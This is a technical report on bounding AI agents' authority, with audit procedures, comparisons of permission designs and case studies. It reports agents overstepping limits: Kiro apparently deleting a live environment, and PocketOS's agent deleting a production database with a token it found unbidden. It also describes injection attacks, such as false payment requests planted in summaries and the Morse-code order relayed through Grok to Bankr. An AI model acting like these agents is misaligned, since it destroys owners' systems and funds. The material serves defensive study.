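The total variation distance (TV) measures how different genuine and forged records look. It is 1 if the two can always be told apart and 0 if they are statistically identical. At 0, the system accepts forgeries exactly as often as genuine records, however good its summaries are.

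Their solution gives the agent and the policy writer different texts. The agent still reads the summary, but the policy writer receives only the user's messages. The software marks these messages with a cryptographic code on arrival and copies them unchanged through each compaction. It also checks that they are complete and in order, so an attacker can't replay an old request or hide a cancellation. If a check fails, the agent gets no permissions.

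In 40 sessions under attack, seven harmful actions succeeded with policies based on the summary. None succeeded with the new design while the agent read the summary. An attacker can still stop the agent from working by making a check fail.

The design doesn't protect a user who tells the agent to pay whatever account the notice lists. The payee then depends on the notice, so the system would have to verify who sent it. The invoice agent avoids this by paying only the account stored in an approved supplier's record.

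OpenAI made a related change to Codex in October 2026. The automatic reviewer that approves the agent's actions now treats a summary as the assistant's words, not the user's. Fei and colleagues altered saved summaries to include a false payment request. The earlier version approved 5 of 33 of these payments, and the new one approved none.

### Protection, refusals, delay and effort

The studies used different tasks and attacks, so their percentages don't rank the methods. They do show where each method puts its costs.

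| Method | Harm prevented | Legitimate work lost | Delay | User effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written Progent templates, tested by Luo and colleagues | High-risk actions in 20.5% of attacks, down from 58.2% | 3.1 points fewer tasks completed | Little when the agent runs | Someone writes and updates the templates |
| PRISM | Down to 6.1% in the same attacks | 1.2 points fewer tasks completed | About 13 minutes of preparation, with 32 sandboxes at once | A question in 6.8% of sessions |
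| Task model, tested by Noyan | Not tested under attack | 23% of tasks lacked a permission | Probably under a second | An approval or a retry for those tasks |
| Policies from authenticated messages, tested by Fei and colleagues | No successful attacks in 40 sessions, down from seven | 13 tasks completed, up from nine | Under half a millisecond for the checks | None added |

The last row compares sessions in which the agent read the summary as a user message. Before compaction, the agent had completed 27 of the 40 tasks, so the summary itself made it less capable. When the software presented the summary as the output of a tool, the agent completed 19.

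User effort could be the main obstacle for the task model. If an agent receives 400 tasks a day and 23% lack a permission, someone has to handle 92 access requests. A person with two hours to do this would have 78 seconds per request. Noyan's system also has a mode that blocks nothing but records what it would have refused. A company could start in this mode and use the records to correct permissions, but would have no extra protection in the meantime.

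None of these results comes from an agent with live signing authority. ToolPrivBench's tools return scripted replies, and SudoBench never carries out a call. Noyan compared predicted permissions with labels and didn't run an agent. PRISM ran agents in simulated environments. Fei and colleagues observed compaction in real products, but the payments went through a test bank. The studies provide evidence about how models choose and how checks behave, but they don't measure losses from a real treasury.

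Setting permissions for each task also changes how often an agent can pay, but not how much it can pay when a task requires it. Suppose a general office assistant has the same payment limits as the invoice agent and the same expected loss from takeovers, $5,000 a year. If only one task in 20 includes permission to pay, and takeovers happen during tasks at random, the expected loss falls to $250 a year. But an attacker who sends a false invoice has chosen a task that includes this permission, so the expected loss from such attacks stays at $5,000. The company still needs the fixed limits in its signing service to keep the worst case at $100,000.

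## Finding authority the agent was not meant to have

The $100,000 bound on the invoice agent depends on the signing service being its only route to the company's money. If the agent can read a file that contains an old banking password, it has a second route that the service's limits don't cover. An authority audit looks for such routes by comparing the authority the owner meant to give the agent with the authority it can use.

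### An audit procedure

An auditor can work in this order:

1. Write down the intended authority, giving each function's targets and limits and the reason the job needs it.
2. For each system the agent contacts, find out whose identity its requests carry. List everything that identity may do, including permissions it inherits from a group, a project or the person who started the agent.
3. Search everything the agent can read for credentials, including files, environment variables, configuration and logs. Find out what each one permits.
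4. List everyone who can add to these permissions, including strangers.
5. Follow the agent's output to every person and program that acts on it, and list what they would do in response.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for each new account or credential, until nothing new turns up.
7. Remove each permission that isn't on the first list, or calculate its worst case and have a named person accept it.

The result is a list of differences:

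excess authority = (own permissions + credentials within reach + permissions others can add + actions others take on its output) − intended authority

The list of intended permissions comes first because someone who starts from the existing permissions will usually find a reason for each of them. In its July 2026 guidance on agent permissions, Microsoft describes how excess access builds up. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the agent only needs to find problems. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems too, so it grants more access than the fixes need and never reviews that decision.

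Settings pages can be wrong or hard to interpret, so the auditor should also test what a credential can do, using an object that nobody needs. To find out whether a token can delete storage volumes, the auditor can create an empty volume and try to delete it with the token. Trying to delete a volume that doesn't exist is less reliable, because some servers return "not found" before they check permissions, and others return it to hide objects from callers without access.

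### Kiro: an engineer's role

Kiro is Amazon's coding agent, which its own engineers also use. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, linked Kiro to a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in mid-December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, engineers let Kiro change a system that customers used, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment." TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* adds that such tools' output did not go through the approval normally required for human work. A senior employee told the Financial Times that there had been two such outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable."

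Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It called the report of a second outage "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment. Amazon called the event brief but did not say how long it lasted, and none of these accounts gives a financial cost.

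Both explanations can be true, since the newspaper's sources describe what the agent did and Amazon describes why it could. Amazon also argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. Amazon is right about how much damage the role allowed, but the agent may still have made a difference. A role can include a dangerous permission for years without harm if the engineers who hold it would never rebuild a live system to fix a fault. An agent that treats rebuilding as an ordinary repair is more likely to use the permission. PocketOS's agent chose the same kind of repair four months later.

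The dispute over whether to blame AI has continued. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents first cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a later "trend of incidents", and that the reference disappeared before the staff meeting about them. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI. An auditor doesn't need to settle the dispute, because the excess permission needs removing either way.

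The warning sign in December was Kiro's role, which gave it the engineer's permissions. An auditor could have listed those permissions and asked whether the repair required each one. If the Financial Times is right about the deletion, the list would have included permission to delete a production environment. The auditor could also have noticed that one person could make such a change without anyone else's approval. By default, Kiro asks the user before it acts, but users can configure which actions it may take, and the setting doesn't reduce what the role permits.

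Giving the agent a separate role that could change the faulty component but not delete the environment around it would have prevented the deletion. Amazon instead announced mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack notes that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. Review would probably have caught a proposal to delete a live environment, but it has the weaknesses of any human approval.

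Restricting an agent in this way may barely reduce its usefulness when most of its work is reading. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for the team running Kiro's own servers. The agent only reads data in 96.9% of its tool calls, and the team can require approval for the rest. In one case the agent produced a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and an engineer decided what to do about it. An agent whose job is to repair systems would need write access more often.

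### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

PocketOS's agent deleted the production database with a credential that nobody had given it. Reports describe the credential differently, but the two first-hand ones are compatible. Crane, the founder, says the token was meant for managing web domains and that the agent found it in a file unrelated to its task. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says it covered the whole account.

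Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have created a narrower token. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root". Abdelwahab says that a user can restrict a project token further, to one environment, so Crane seems to be wrong on that point. But Abdelwahab mentions no way to limit which operations that token allows, and the only option he describes as having granular permissions is meant for outside applications. Crane therefore seems largely right about operations, and a token restricted to the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume.

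The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, according to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system used to test changes, and was trying to fix a mismatched credential. The deletion took nine seconds. When Crane asked why, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action, but the mistake is plausible because nothing in the token restricted it to staging.

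Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, and the most recent copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. Tom's Hardware reports that it later did, apparently in full. The lasting harm was therefore the disruption and the repair work, and Crane's account includes no estimate of their cost.

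An auditor could have found this access token by searching the project's files, and a test on an empty volume would have shown within minutes that the token could delete storage. The auditor could also have worked out from the backup documentation that one call could delete both the data and its backups.

PocketOS could have prevented this deletion by keeping the token in a password store that the agent couldn't open. But a company can miss a token when it searches for exposed ones, so PocketOS also needed a control that works when the agent finds one. A daily backup with another provider would have reduced the missing data from three months to at most a day. If Railway's 48-hour delay had already applied to the API, PocketOS could have restored everything immediately.

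### Grok and Bankr: a gift and a public reply

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers questions in public posts on the social network X. Bankr trades cryptocurrency on instructions in ordinary language, including posts on X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's, and whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that Bankr's founder, known as 0xDeployer, said nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet.

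On 4 May 2026 an attacker emptied much of this wallet with a post in Morse code. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack from public posts, though the attacker had already deleted the original message:

1. The wallet held a Bankr Club Membership, a token that reportedly widened its power to make transfers.
2. The attacker posted the Morse code and got Grok to translate it.
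3. Grok's public reply contained the translation, an instruction to Bankr's bot to send tokens to the attacker.
4. The bot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion DRB, a token that trades on the blockchain Base.

Nobody stole a key. Grok was a confused deputy, because the attacker's words acquired the authority of Grok's account when Grok repeated them.

BeInCrypto reports that the attacker sent the membership token to the wallet as part of the attack, while CryptoSlate reports that the attacker found it already there. If the attacker sent it, a stranger widened the wallet's powers without anyone's consent, since anyone can send a token to a public blockchain address. If the token was already there, an inventory of the wallet would have revealed the wider powers before the attack.

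The loss figures range from $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto uses $150,000 in its headline and $174,000 for the value at the time of the transfer. CryptoSlate gives $155,000 to $200,000, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives about $200,000. All of them describe the same 3 billion tokens and differ only in the price per token, which ranges from 0.005 cents to about 0.0067 cents. The attacker sold quickly, and a large sale lowers the price of a thinly traded token, so the proceeds may have been smaller than any of these valuations. The $174,000 figure is a reasonable estimate of the value that left the wallet.

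According to 0xDeployer, 80% of the funds came back, which is about $139,000 if the total is valued at $174,000. Some reports described the remaining $35,000 or so as an informal reward for finding the flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, called the whole event theft and said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details. The recovery therefore depended on identifying the attacker, and no limit in the system contributed to it.

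The clearest warning had come fourteen months earlier, on 7 March 2025, when, as Bankless reports, another user persuaded Grok to hand over about 4 ether in trading fees from the same wallet. Bankr then stopped its bot from responding to Grok, but left this block out when it later rewrote the bot. An auditor who kept a list of past incidents could have tested the new version by repeating the 2025 attack with a few cents in the wallet.

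If Bankr had allowed transfers only to a list of permitted recipients, it would have stopped this one, however the attacker disguised the request. A limit of $1,000 in any 24 hours would have cut the loss from $174,000 to $1,000 if someone had noticed within a day. CryptoSlate also suggests checking Grok's replies for text that resembles a command, but the filter would have to recognise every way of phrasing or encoding one.

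Bankr has restored the block on Grok and offers account owners several optional controls. One restricts which IP addresses can use an owner's API key, but it would not have helped here because the order arrived as a public post. Another stops the bot from acting on replies on X, which would have prevented the theft. However, an owner has to turn it on, and according to 0xDeployer, Grok's wallet had no administrator to do so.

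### What official guidance asks an auditor to find

Microsoft recommends giving each agent a separate identity, a named owner, and roles based on its tasks, and recording each action. FINOS, a foundation that develops open-source software for finance, recommends similar measures in its *Agent Authority Least Privilege Framework*, with more detail on enforcement.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still developing its advice. It first addressed the subject in February 2026 with a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). In September it finalised general guidelines for protecting access tokens (NIST, 2026), and in October it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project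 is releasing material in stages and collecting comments as it goes. An auditor can use this material as a checklist, but it isn't yet a finished standard that an agent could pass or fail.

The first problem NIST describes in *Back to the Future* (August 2026) is that people give an agent their own credentials, so the receiving system records the person as the author of everything the agent does. NIST also warns that an agent running under a developer's account on a local machine can impersonate the developer and use all of the developer's access. An auditor can check whether an agent has its own identity by having it make one harmless change and then reading the name in the receiving system's log.

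If several agents share a credential and one misbehaves, the log doesn't show which one acted, and staff may hesitate to cancel the credential because that would stop all of them.

Guidance differs on how long an identity should last. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, recommends short-lived identities bound to verifiable facts, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model, which the system would check at every critical operation. Microsoft prefers a stable identity with temporary permissions, which makes an agent's history easier to follow. A company could do both by keeping a permanent name for the records and issuing short-lived credentials tied to the code. A rewrite like Bankr's would then invalidate the old credential and require someone to approve the new version, though that person would still have to notice that the old safeguard was missing.

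KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reports that AWS announced separate identities for agents, in preview, about a year after the Kiro outage. These identities address the problem of an agent working under an engineer's role. A separate identity would not have restrained PocketOS's agent, though, because that agent found and used another credential.

NIST points to a partial remedy called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, in which the server accepts a token only if the client also signs each request with a private key. An agent that finds a token in a file then cannot use it unless it can also use the private key.

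Microsoft wants each agent to have a named owner, who approves its permissions and responds to incidents, and a written statement of its purpose. A name in a register proves little, so the auditor should ask the owner to describe the agent's limits from memory and to suspend it during the meeting. Owners also leave, so each agent needs a deputy owner and a rule that suspends it when neither person is available.

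Microsoft suggests task-based roles as small as "Create a draft ticket", with separate roles for reading and writing. FINOS recommends a table of every interface and data source that each type of agent may use, with a business reason for each permission and a history of changes. That table can serve as the list of intended authority in the audit's first step, and the audit can then flag for removal any permission that nobody can justify.

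Such a table can miss an agent that runs commands on a computer. FINOS warns that an agent with a command line can bypass the gateway that checks its other requests, so the operating system has to enforce the limits. A list of approved command names isn't enough, because the rule also has to check the path. The command "rm -rf ./build" deletes one folder of temporary files, while "rm -rf /" uses the same program and options but attempts to delete everything on the machine.

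FINOS also recommends preventing the agent from changing certain configuration files, such as build instructions and scripts that run automatically when someone saves code. An agent with no right to publish software might still add a line to a build file, and the company's build server would later run that line with its own, wider permissions. These files belong in the audit's fifth step, along with other agents that read the agent's messages.

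Microsoft says the log entry for each action should contain the agent's identity, the role and scope it used, the resource, the action, the user it acted for and the time. An identifier should link the agent's request to the resulting change in every other system. A log that contains only the model's replies is useless for an investigation, because it doesn't show what the tools did. FINOS adds that the log should include refused attempts, since a series of them may mean that an agent is searching for a way around its limits.

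The auditor can look for unknown payment routes by comparing the bank's records with the signing service's. If the bank lists 412 payments in a month and the signing service lists 409 for the same account, three payments bypassed the service, and the auditor has to find out which credential authorised them. This comparison works only if the agent can't edit either list. It also finds only routes that have already been used, so the auditor still has to search for credentials.

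None of these documents measures how much its recommendations reduce losses. The three incidents are reasonable evidence that the gaps are real, but they can't show how often a company that followed all the advice would still miss something.

### An audit of the invoice agent

Suppose an auditor compares the invoice agent's written policy with what it can actually do and finds four differences.

| Finding | Where it came from | Worst case | Correction |
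|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can edit supplier records | Its account belongs to the finance staff group | Payments that people approve go to a thief | Remove it from the group and give it its own role |
| An old script contains a bank password with no payment limit | The script is on the agent's machine | $40 million | Cancel the password |
| The help desk can add the agent to any group | A default setting in the company directory | Whatever the most powerful group permits | Require the finance manager's approval |
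| A refund program pays every entry in a spreadsheet that the agent writes | Nobody listed the program as a reader of the agent's output | $300,000, the balance of the refund account | Match each refund to an approved return |

The password raises the maximum loss from $100,000 to the whole treasury, even though every rule in the signing service works, so the owner should deal with it first. Cancelling it might break the script, so the owner should find out what the script does. But a few hours of failed reports matter much less than the risk of leaving the password active over a weekend.

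With the password gone, the agent could still send out $400,000: $100,000 through the signing service and $300,000 through the refund program. Matching refunds to approved returns removes most of the $300,000. The group membership needs correcting on the same day, because the agent's policy sets no limit on payments that people approve. The help desk's power does no harm until someone uses it, but that person could undo the other corrections with one click.

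The search also has to cover places where credentials could appear later. A colleague might paste a password into an invoice comment the day after the audit, and the agent would read it. Software can scan for credentials every night, but tracing who acts on the agent's output takes a person's time, so the company might do that every quarter and whenever someone adds a tool, changes a group or rewrites part of the system.

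## Testing the limits before widening them

An agent can pass an audit, hold only the authority its owner intended, and still do harm within its limits. On 10 March 2026, an automated agent at the lending protocol Aave made a single change that was within all of the agent's limits. The change lowered the price Aave used for one kind of collateral, and 34 borrowers lost collateral in forced sales.

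Aave's risk agents are rule-based automation, not a language model. *[ARFC] Manual Risk Agents (manual AGRS migration)*, a proposal on Aave's governance forum, describes their updates as "algorithmically generated and pushed." But the tests that would have caught the fault suit a language-model agent equally well, because they examine what the limits permit regardless of how the agent makes its choices.

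### From a calculation to a live setting

Aave has many risk parameters for each asset, such as a supply cap (the most that people may deposit in total) and a borrow cap. Its token holders govern by vote, which takes days, so they let agents make small changes without one. Chaos Labs and BGD Labs' *[ARFC] Chaos Risk Agents* and Chaos Labs' *Chaos Agents* describe the path of a change:

1. Software belonging to Chaos Labs, a firm that then managed risk for Aave, calculates a new value outside the blockchain.
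2. The software publishes the value in a contract called the Risk Oracle, which stores recommendations and has no power over Aave.
3. Another contract, the Agent Hub, reads the recommendation. It checks that the emergency stop is off, that the recommendation is still valid and unused, and that enough time has passed since the last change.
4. The hub calls an agent contract that handles only this type of parameter. The agent contract checks that the new value is close enough to the current one.
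5. The agent contract changes the parameter. Aave accepts the change because the contract holds a role called RISK_ADMIN.

Chaos Labs never holds RISK_ADMIN. According to *AGRS (Risk Stewards) migration to Risk Agents*, only Aave's governance contract, which acts after a vote, can change the permitted ranges. An attacker who took over Chaos Labs' software could publish any number, but the agent contract would pass on only numbers within the permitted ranges.

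These were some of the limits in early 2026, including those that *Risk Agents maintenance proposal* set for new agents:

| Parameter | Largest change | Shortest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Supply and borrow caps | 30% of the current value | 3 days |
| Extra interest when borrowers have taken nearly all of a dollar token | 2 percentage points | 8 hours |
| Reference exchange rate for a price ceiling | 3% of the current value | 3 days |
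| Yearly growth allowance for that ceiling | 10% of the current value | 3 days |

### How percentage limits compound

A limit of 30% every three days still allows large changes over time, because each increase raises the base for the next one. An agent that makes the first increase immediately can make the tenth 27 days later, bringing the cap to 1.3¹⁰, or about 13.8, times its original size. It could raise a $10 million cap to $138 million this way without breaking the limit. Ten cuts of 30% would leave less than 3% of the original cap.

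In general, if V is the starting value, r the largest relative increase, W the wait between changes and T the time until someone stops the agent, the highest value it can reach is

V × (1 + r)^(⌊T/W⌋ + 1)

The range check compares each new value only with the last one, so it wouldn't catch a month of steady increases, though somebody would probably notice them. The owner can add a limit over a longer period, such as requiring a vote before the value more than doubles within 30 days. Capping each increase at 7.2% would also limit ten increases to about a doubling, but the agent could then barely respond to a sudden rise in demand.

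### The update of 10 March 2026

The agent that failed maintained a price ceiling for wstETH, a token that represents ether earning staking rewards. Each wstETH is worth a slowly rising amount of stETH, a related token that closely tracks ether. An attacker who could inflate this exchange rate could borrow too much against wstETH, so Aave uses a system called CAPO to cap it. CAPO stores a past exchange rate and a timestamp for it, then allows a fixed yearly growth from that point:

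ceiling = stored rate × (1 + yearly growth × age of the timestamp in years)

If the real rate is above the ceiling, Aave uses the ceiling.

Chaos Labs published the figures for the failure in *Post-Mortem*. The stored rate, 1.1572, was badly out of date. The software calculated that it should be 1.2282, the real rate seven days earlier. The 3% limit allowed only 1.1572 × 1.03 = 1.1919, so the agent stored that. The timestamp had no such limit and moved all the way to seven days earlier.

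The stored pair was now wrong, because the rate had not been 1.1919 a week earlier. CAPO added a week's growth to that figure and set a ceiling of about 1.1939. The real rate was about 1.2288, so Aave valued wstETH 2.85% too low.

That error was enough to hurt borrowers in E-Mode, a setting that allows larger loans when the collateral and the borrowed asset usually move together. Suppose a borrower had 100 wstETH, worth 122.9 ETH, and Aave allowed debt of up to 95% of that, or 116.7 ETH. A debt of 115 ETH was safe until the false price lowered the limit to 113.4 ETH. Anyone could then repay part of the loan and take collateral at a discount. Liquidators, traders who use software to find such loans, took about 10,938 wstETH.

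The borrowers lost about 512 ETH. Liquidators gained about 382 ETH of this from the false price, which matches 10,938 × (1.2288 − 1.1939), and about 116 ETH in bonuses, while Aave collected about 13 ETH in fees. LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* (2026) values the loss at $1.03 million and says the price stayed too low for more than four hours. The $26 million reported in headlines was the value of the collateral sold, and those sales also paid off debt. Aave recovered about 155 ETH, and Chaos Labs proposed that its treasury cover the rest.

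### Two accounts of the cause

In its first report, Chaos Labs blamed "an onchain configuration misalignment" and said that neither CAPO nor its own software had a design flaw. The company accepted responsibility as the operator when it replied to questions under its *Post-Mortem*. It called the failure an integration gap that could arise only because nobody had updated the stored rate for over a year. The rate normally moves by 0.06% to 0.08% a week, far below the 3% limit, but this update needed a move of 6.1%.

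LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026) traces the cause to the off-chain software. LlamaRisk was Aave's other risk manager and was asking for the power to co-sign updates, so it had a stake in the conclusion. The *Post-Mortem* argues that the contract's 3% limit was fixed and public, and that Chaos Labs' software was supposed to produce updates that worked within it. It also notes that this was the CAPO agent's first update.

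LlamaRisk has the better case. The agent's launch proposal gave outdated stored rates as a reason for creating it, so its first updates were bound to start from old values. In late April, seven other assets on the agent's list still needed ceiling increases of 5.4% to 6.7% on Ethereum (LlamaRisk, 2026), so they would have hit the same 3% limit as wstETH.

The contract could also have caught the mistake. According to LlamaRisk, it checks that each new pair has a timestamp later than the stored one and at most 180 days old, and that the new rate is nonzero and no higher than the real one. These rules prevent a ceiling that starts too high, but none of them compares the finished ceiling with the real rate.

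### Extreme values and linked parameters

Before anyone approves an agent, LlamaRisk recommends asking what would happen if it made the most extreme update its limits permit. An outsider can do this without seeing the agent's code, which matters because LlamaRisk had no access to Chaos Labs' software and a language-model agent has no such code to read.

For CAPO, the tester also has to change the rate and the timestamp together. The table assumes growth of 9% a year, which roughly reproduces the reported ceiling:

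| Stored rate | Age of timestamp | Ceiling | Compared with the real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1572 (no change) | 25 months (no change) | 1.373 | 11.7% above |
| 1.1572 (no change) | 7 days | 1.159 | 5.7% below |
| 1.1919 (3% increase) | 7 days | 1.194 | 2.8% below |
| 1.1919 (3% increase) | 130 days | 1.230 | 0.1% above |
| 1.2282 (full increase) | 7 days | 1.230 | 0.1% above |

A tester who changed only the rate would have found nothing wrong, because a higher rate with the old timestamp raises the ceiling. Changing only the timestamp gives a result twice as bad as the real incident, and the limits allowed it. If the 3% limit also allowed decreases, as the phrase "relative change" in the launch proposal suggests, the ceiling could have been 8.5% too low.

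The 130-day row is close to Chaos Labs' planned correction. When the rate can't reach its target in one step, the software would use an older timestamp that gives the intended ceiling.

A stricter limit on the stored rate would not have helped. Human risk managers using a separate process could move that rate by 5%. A 5% step with the same timestamp would have left the ceiling only about 1% too low. The tighter limit on the rate made the mismatch worse because the timestamp had no matching limit.

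A tester can take the lowest permitted value, the current value and the highest permitted value of each parameter, then try every combination. Three parameters give 27 combinations and ten give 59,049. A program may still manage that many, but covering every pair of values from two different parameters takes at most 405 tests. The tester should start from the values stored in the live system, however old, then repeat the tests with deliberately outdated values.

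Range tests don't show whether an agent does its job. Another of Chaos Labs' automated systems set the extra interest for nearly exhausted markets. LlamaRisk reports that in February 2026, during a shortage of ether, the system lowered this interest when its published method called for an increase, and the value stayed below its stated minimum for over 125 hours. Catching this requires a test that compares the agent's output with its specification during a simulated shortage.

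### Simulating an action before it runs

Extreme-value tests happen before launch. A simulation can also check each action just before it takes effect. On a blockchain, the checking software can work like this:

1. Copy the current state of the blockchain to a private test version, called a fork.
2. Send the exact update through the copied hub and agent contract.
3. Read everything that depends on the changed value. For wstETH this includes prices in two Aave markets, Core and Prime, because they share one price feed.
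4. Refuse the update if a result breaks a rule set in advance, such as "no price may fall by more than 0.5%" or "no healthy loan may become open to liquidation."
5. If the update passes, send it to the live system immediately. Otherwise, stop and alert a person.

LlamaRisk says this test, or just comparing the new ceiling with the real rate, would have exposed the fault before anyone sent the transaction. Chaos Labs has since said it will add the comparison to its software.

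The comparison would be safer in the contract, where faulty software can't skip it. When a forum member suggested pausing liquidations after an abnormal price fall, Chaos Labs objected that CAPO must be able to hold the price below the reported rate, or it couldn't reject an inflated rate. That is a fair objection to a general pause, but it doesn't apply to a rule that refuses new settings that would put the ceiling below the current rate. If an attacker inflated the rate, the rule would leave the existing ceiling in place, and CAPO would still hold the price down.

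A simulation on a fork can show that 34 accounts have become open to liquidation, but not how traders will react or what will happen at a bank. Outside blockchains, a company can use a staging copy of its systems, provided that an agent working there cannot reach the originals, as one could at PocketOS.

A delay before execution would also have helped. According to Rekt's *Aave*, the hub carried out the faulty update one block, or about 12 seconds, after Chaos Labs' software submitted it. The proposal for manual risk agents would put a one-day timelock on changes that people initiate and let LlamaRisk cancel them. It suggests a similar arrangement for automated agents later, with different delays. A one-day wait would do almost no harm for wstETH, since the actual rate rises by about 0.01% a day, but an agent that adjusts interest rates every eight hours couldn't wait that long.

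### Widening authority in stages

Aave had introduced its earlier automation gradually. BGD Labs, a firm that developed Aave's software, proposed a pilot to adjust interest rates for one asset in one market. An automated system for supply and borrow caps started on one network, Arbitrum, in February 2025. After 55 updates without a reported problem, *Caps AGRS activation on Base/Avalanche* extended it to two more networks under the same 30% limit.

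By May 2025 the system had made 140 updates. Chaos Labs' *[ARFC] Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Constraint Specification* (2025) then set out what the system should leave to people: assets listed for less than 30 days, assets that serve as collateral only in E-Mode, and markets with caps below $5 million. The stated reason was that automated calculations would be unreliable for new or small markets. When Aave later extended its interest-rate agent to more networks, the proposal cut the agent's maximum step for dollar tokens from four percentage points to two.

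The CAPO agent, by contrast, started with permission to change ceilings for 14 assets. Rekt, citing analysts at YAM, reports that the software had produced a similar mismatch for wstETH about a month before the incident. The agent was not yet connected, so the mismatch had no effect. Apparently nobody noticed it, and a period of observation protects users only if somebody examines the output.

An owner can widen an agent's authority in these stages:

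1. Let the agent calculate actions without a credential that could carry them out. Compare each result with what staff did, and explain every difference.
2. Let it propose actions for a person to approve, and record the reason for every refusal. Run the extreme-value tests before going further.
3. Let it execute small actions on a few targets, while someone who can revoke its key is on duty.
4. Raise one limit at a time. Before each increase, recalculate the worst case and repeat the extreme-value tests at the new limit.
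5. Go back to proposals when someone changes the model, code, tools or data, when the agent takes on a new type of action, or when it restarts after a long gap.

With a revocation time of 36 hours, the invoice agent might move through the stages like this:

| Authority | Evidence needed to move on | Worst direct loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reads invoices and records what it would pay | 300 results that match correct payments by staff | None |
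| Proposes every payment | 300 correct proposals and no failed extreme-value test | Bad payments that the finance manager approves |
| Pays up to $500, within $2,500 in any 24 hours | 300 correct payments and a successful revocation rehearsal | $5,000 |
| Pays up to $2,500, within $12,500 in any 24 hours | Another 300 correct payments, mostly above $500 | $25,000 |
| Pays up to $10,000, within $50,000 in any 24 hours | Continued checks on a sample | $100,000 |

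At 10,000 payments a year, the company receives 300 invoices in about eight working days. Small invoices may be simpler than large ones, so the company should count mostly larger payments before the last increase. Someone also has to check each payment against the order and the delivery, because an overpaid supplier may not complain.

### What 300 faultless trials show

If an agent got 1% of its actions wrong, the chance of 300 correct actions in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So after 300 trials without an error, the owner can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. At 100 actions a day, the agent could still make about one error daily.

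| Highest remaining error rate at 100 actions a day | Faultless trials needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| One error a day | 300 | 3 days |
| One error a month | 9,000 | 90 days |
| One error a year | About 110,000 | 3 years |

If one of the 300 trials fails, the error rate could be as high as 1.6%. The owner would need 473 trials in total, with only that one failure, to bring that upper limit back below 1%. If the owner corrects the fault, the earlier successes no longer count, because the corrected agent is a different one and may have new faults.

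By the same calculation, Aave's 55 updates on Arbitrum were consistent with an error rate of up to 5.3%. Extending the system was still reasonable, since each change was small and raising a supply cap doesn't force anyone to sell collateral. But the record was weak evidence that the updates were correct, because a cap that is too high may cause no loss until an attacker exploits it.

The calculation also assumes that future actions resemble the trials. Rekt reports that Aave's automated system had delivered more than 1,200 sets of updates without an incident before March 2026. For updates of the same kind, that would put the error rate below 0.25%. But none of them was a wstETH update by the new CAPO agent, whose first one failed.

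Ordinary trials are a poor test of whether an agent can withstand attacks. Suppose one invoice in 10,000 contains wording that would make the agent pay the wrong amount. A random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one, but an attacker who discovers the wording can use it in every invoice they send. The company should hire people to attack the agent at each stage. Even if they fail, other attackers may succeed, so the company still needs limits that keep the worst case bearable.

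### Pressure to loosen the limits

Chaos Labs announced its departure from Aave in April 2026, and its automated updates stopped on 8 April. People then had to make the updates through Aave's Risk Stewards, a process in which LlamaRisk and the developer Aave Labs must both sign each change. LlamaRisk's July *Monthly Community Update* (2026) lists 20 sets of changes. By August, a replacement for one of the automated systems was ready for an activation vote, but people were still changing the caps, according to that month's *Monthly Community Update* (2026).

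Earlier, in the second quarter of 2026, LlamaRisk proposed cutting the stewards' waiting period from 72 hours to 36 for six parameters. It explains in *[ARFC] Risk Stewards Cooldown Reduction & Umbrella Pauser Role Reassignment* that it had lowered many caps to just above actual use to limit Aave's exposure. When demand for a sound asset rose suddenly, the cap blocked new deposits, and the stewards couldn't raise it again until the 72 hours had passed. The proposal kept the longer wait for collateral settings and price ceilings, where a mistake can harm existing borrowers.

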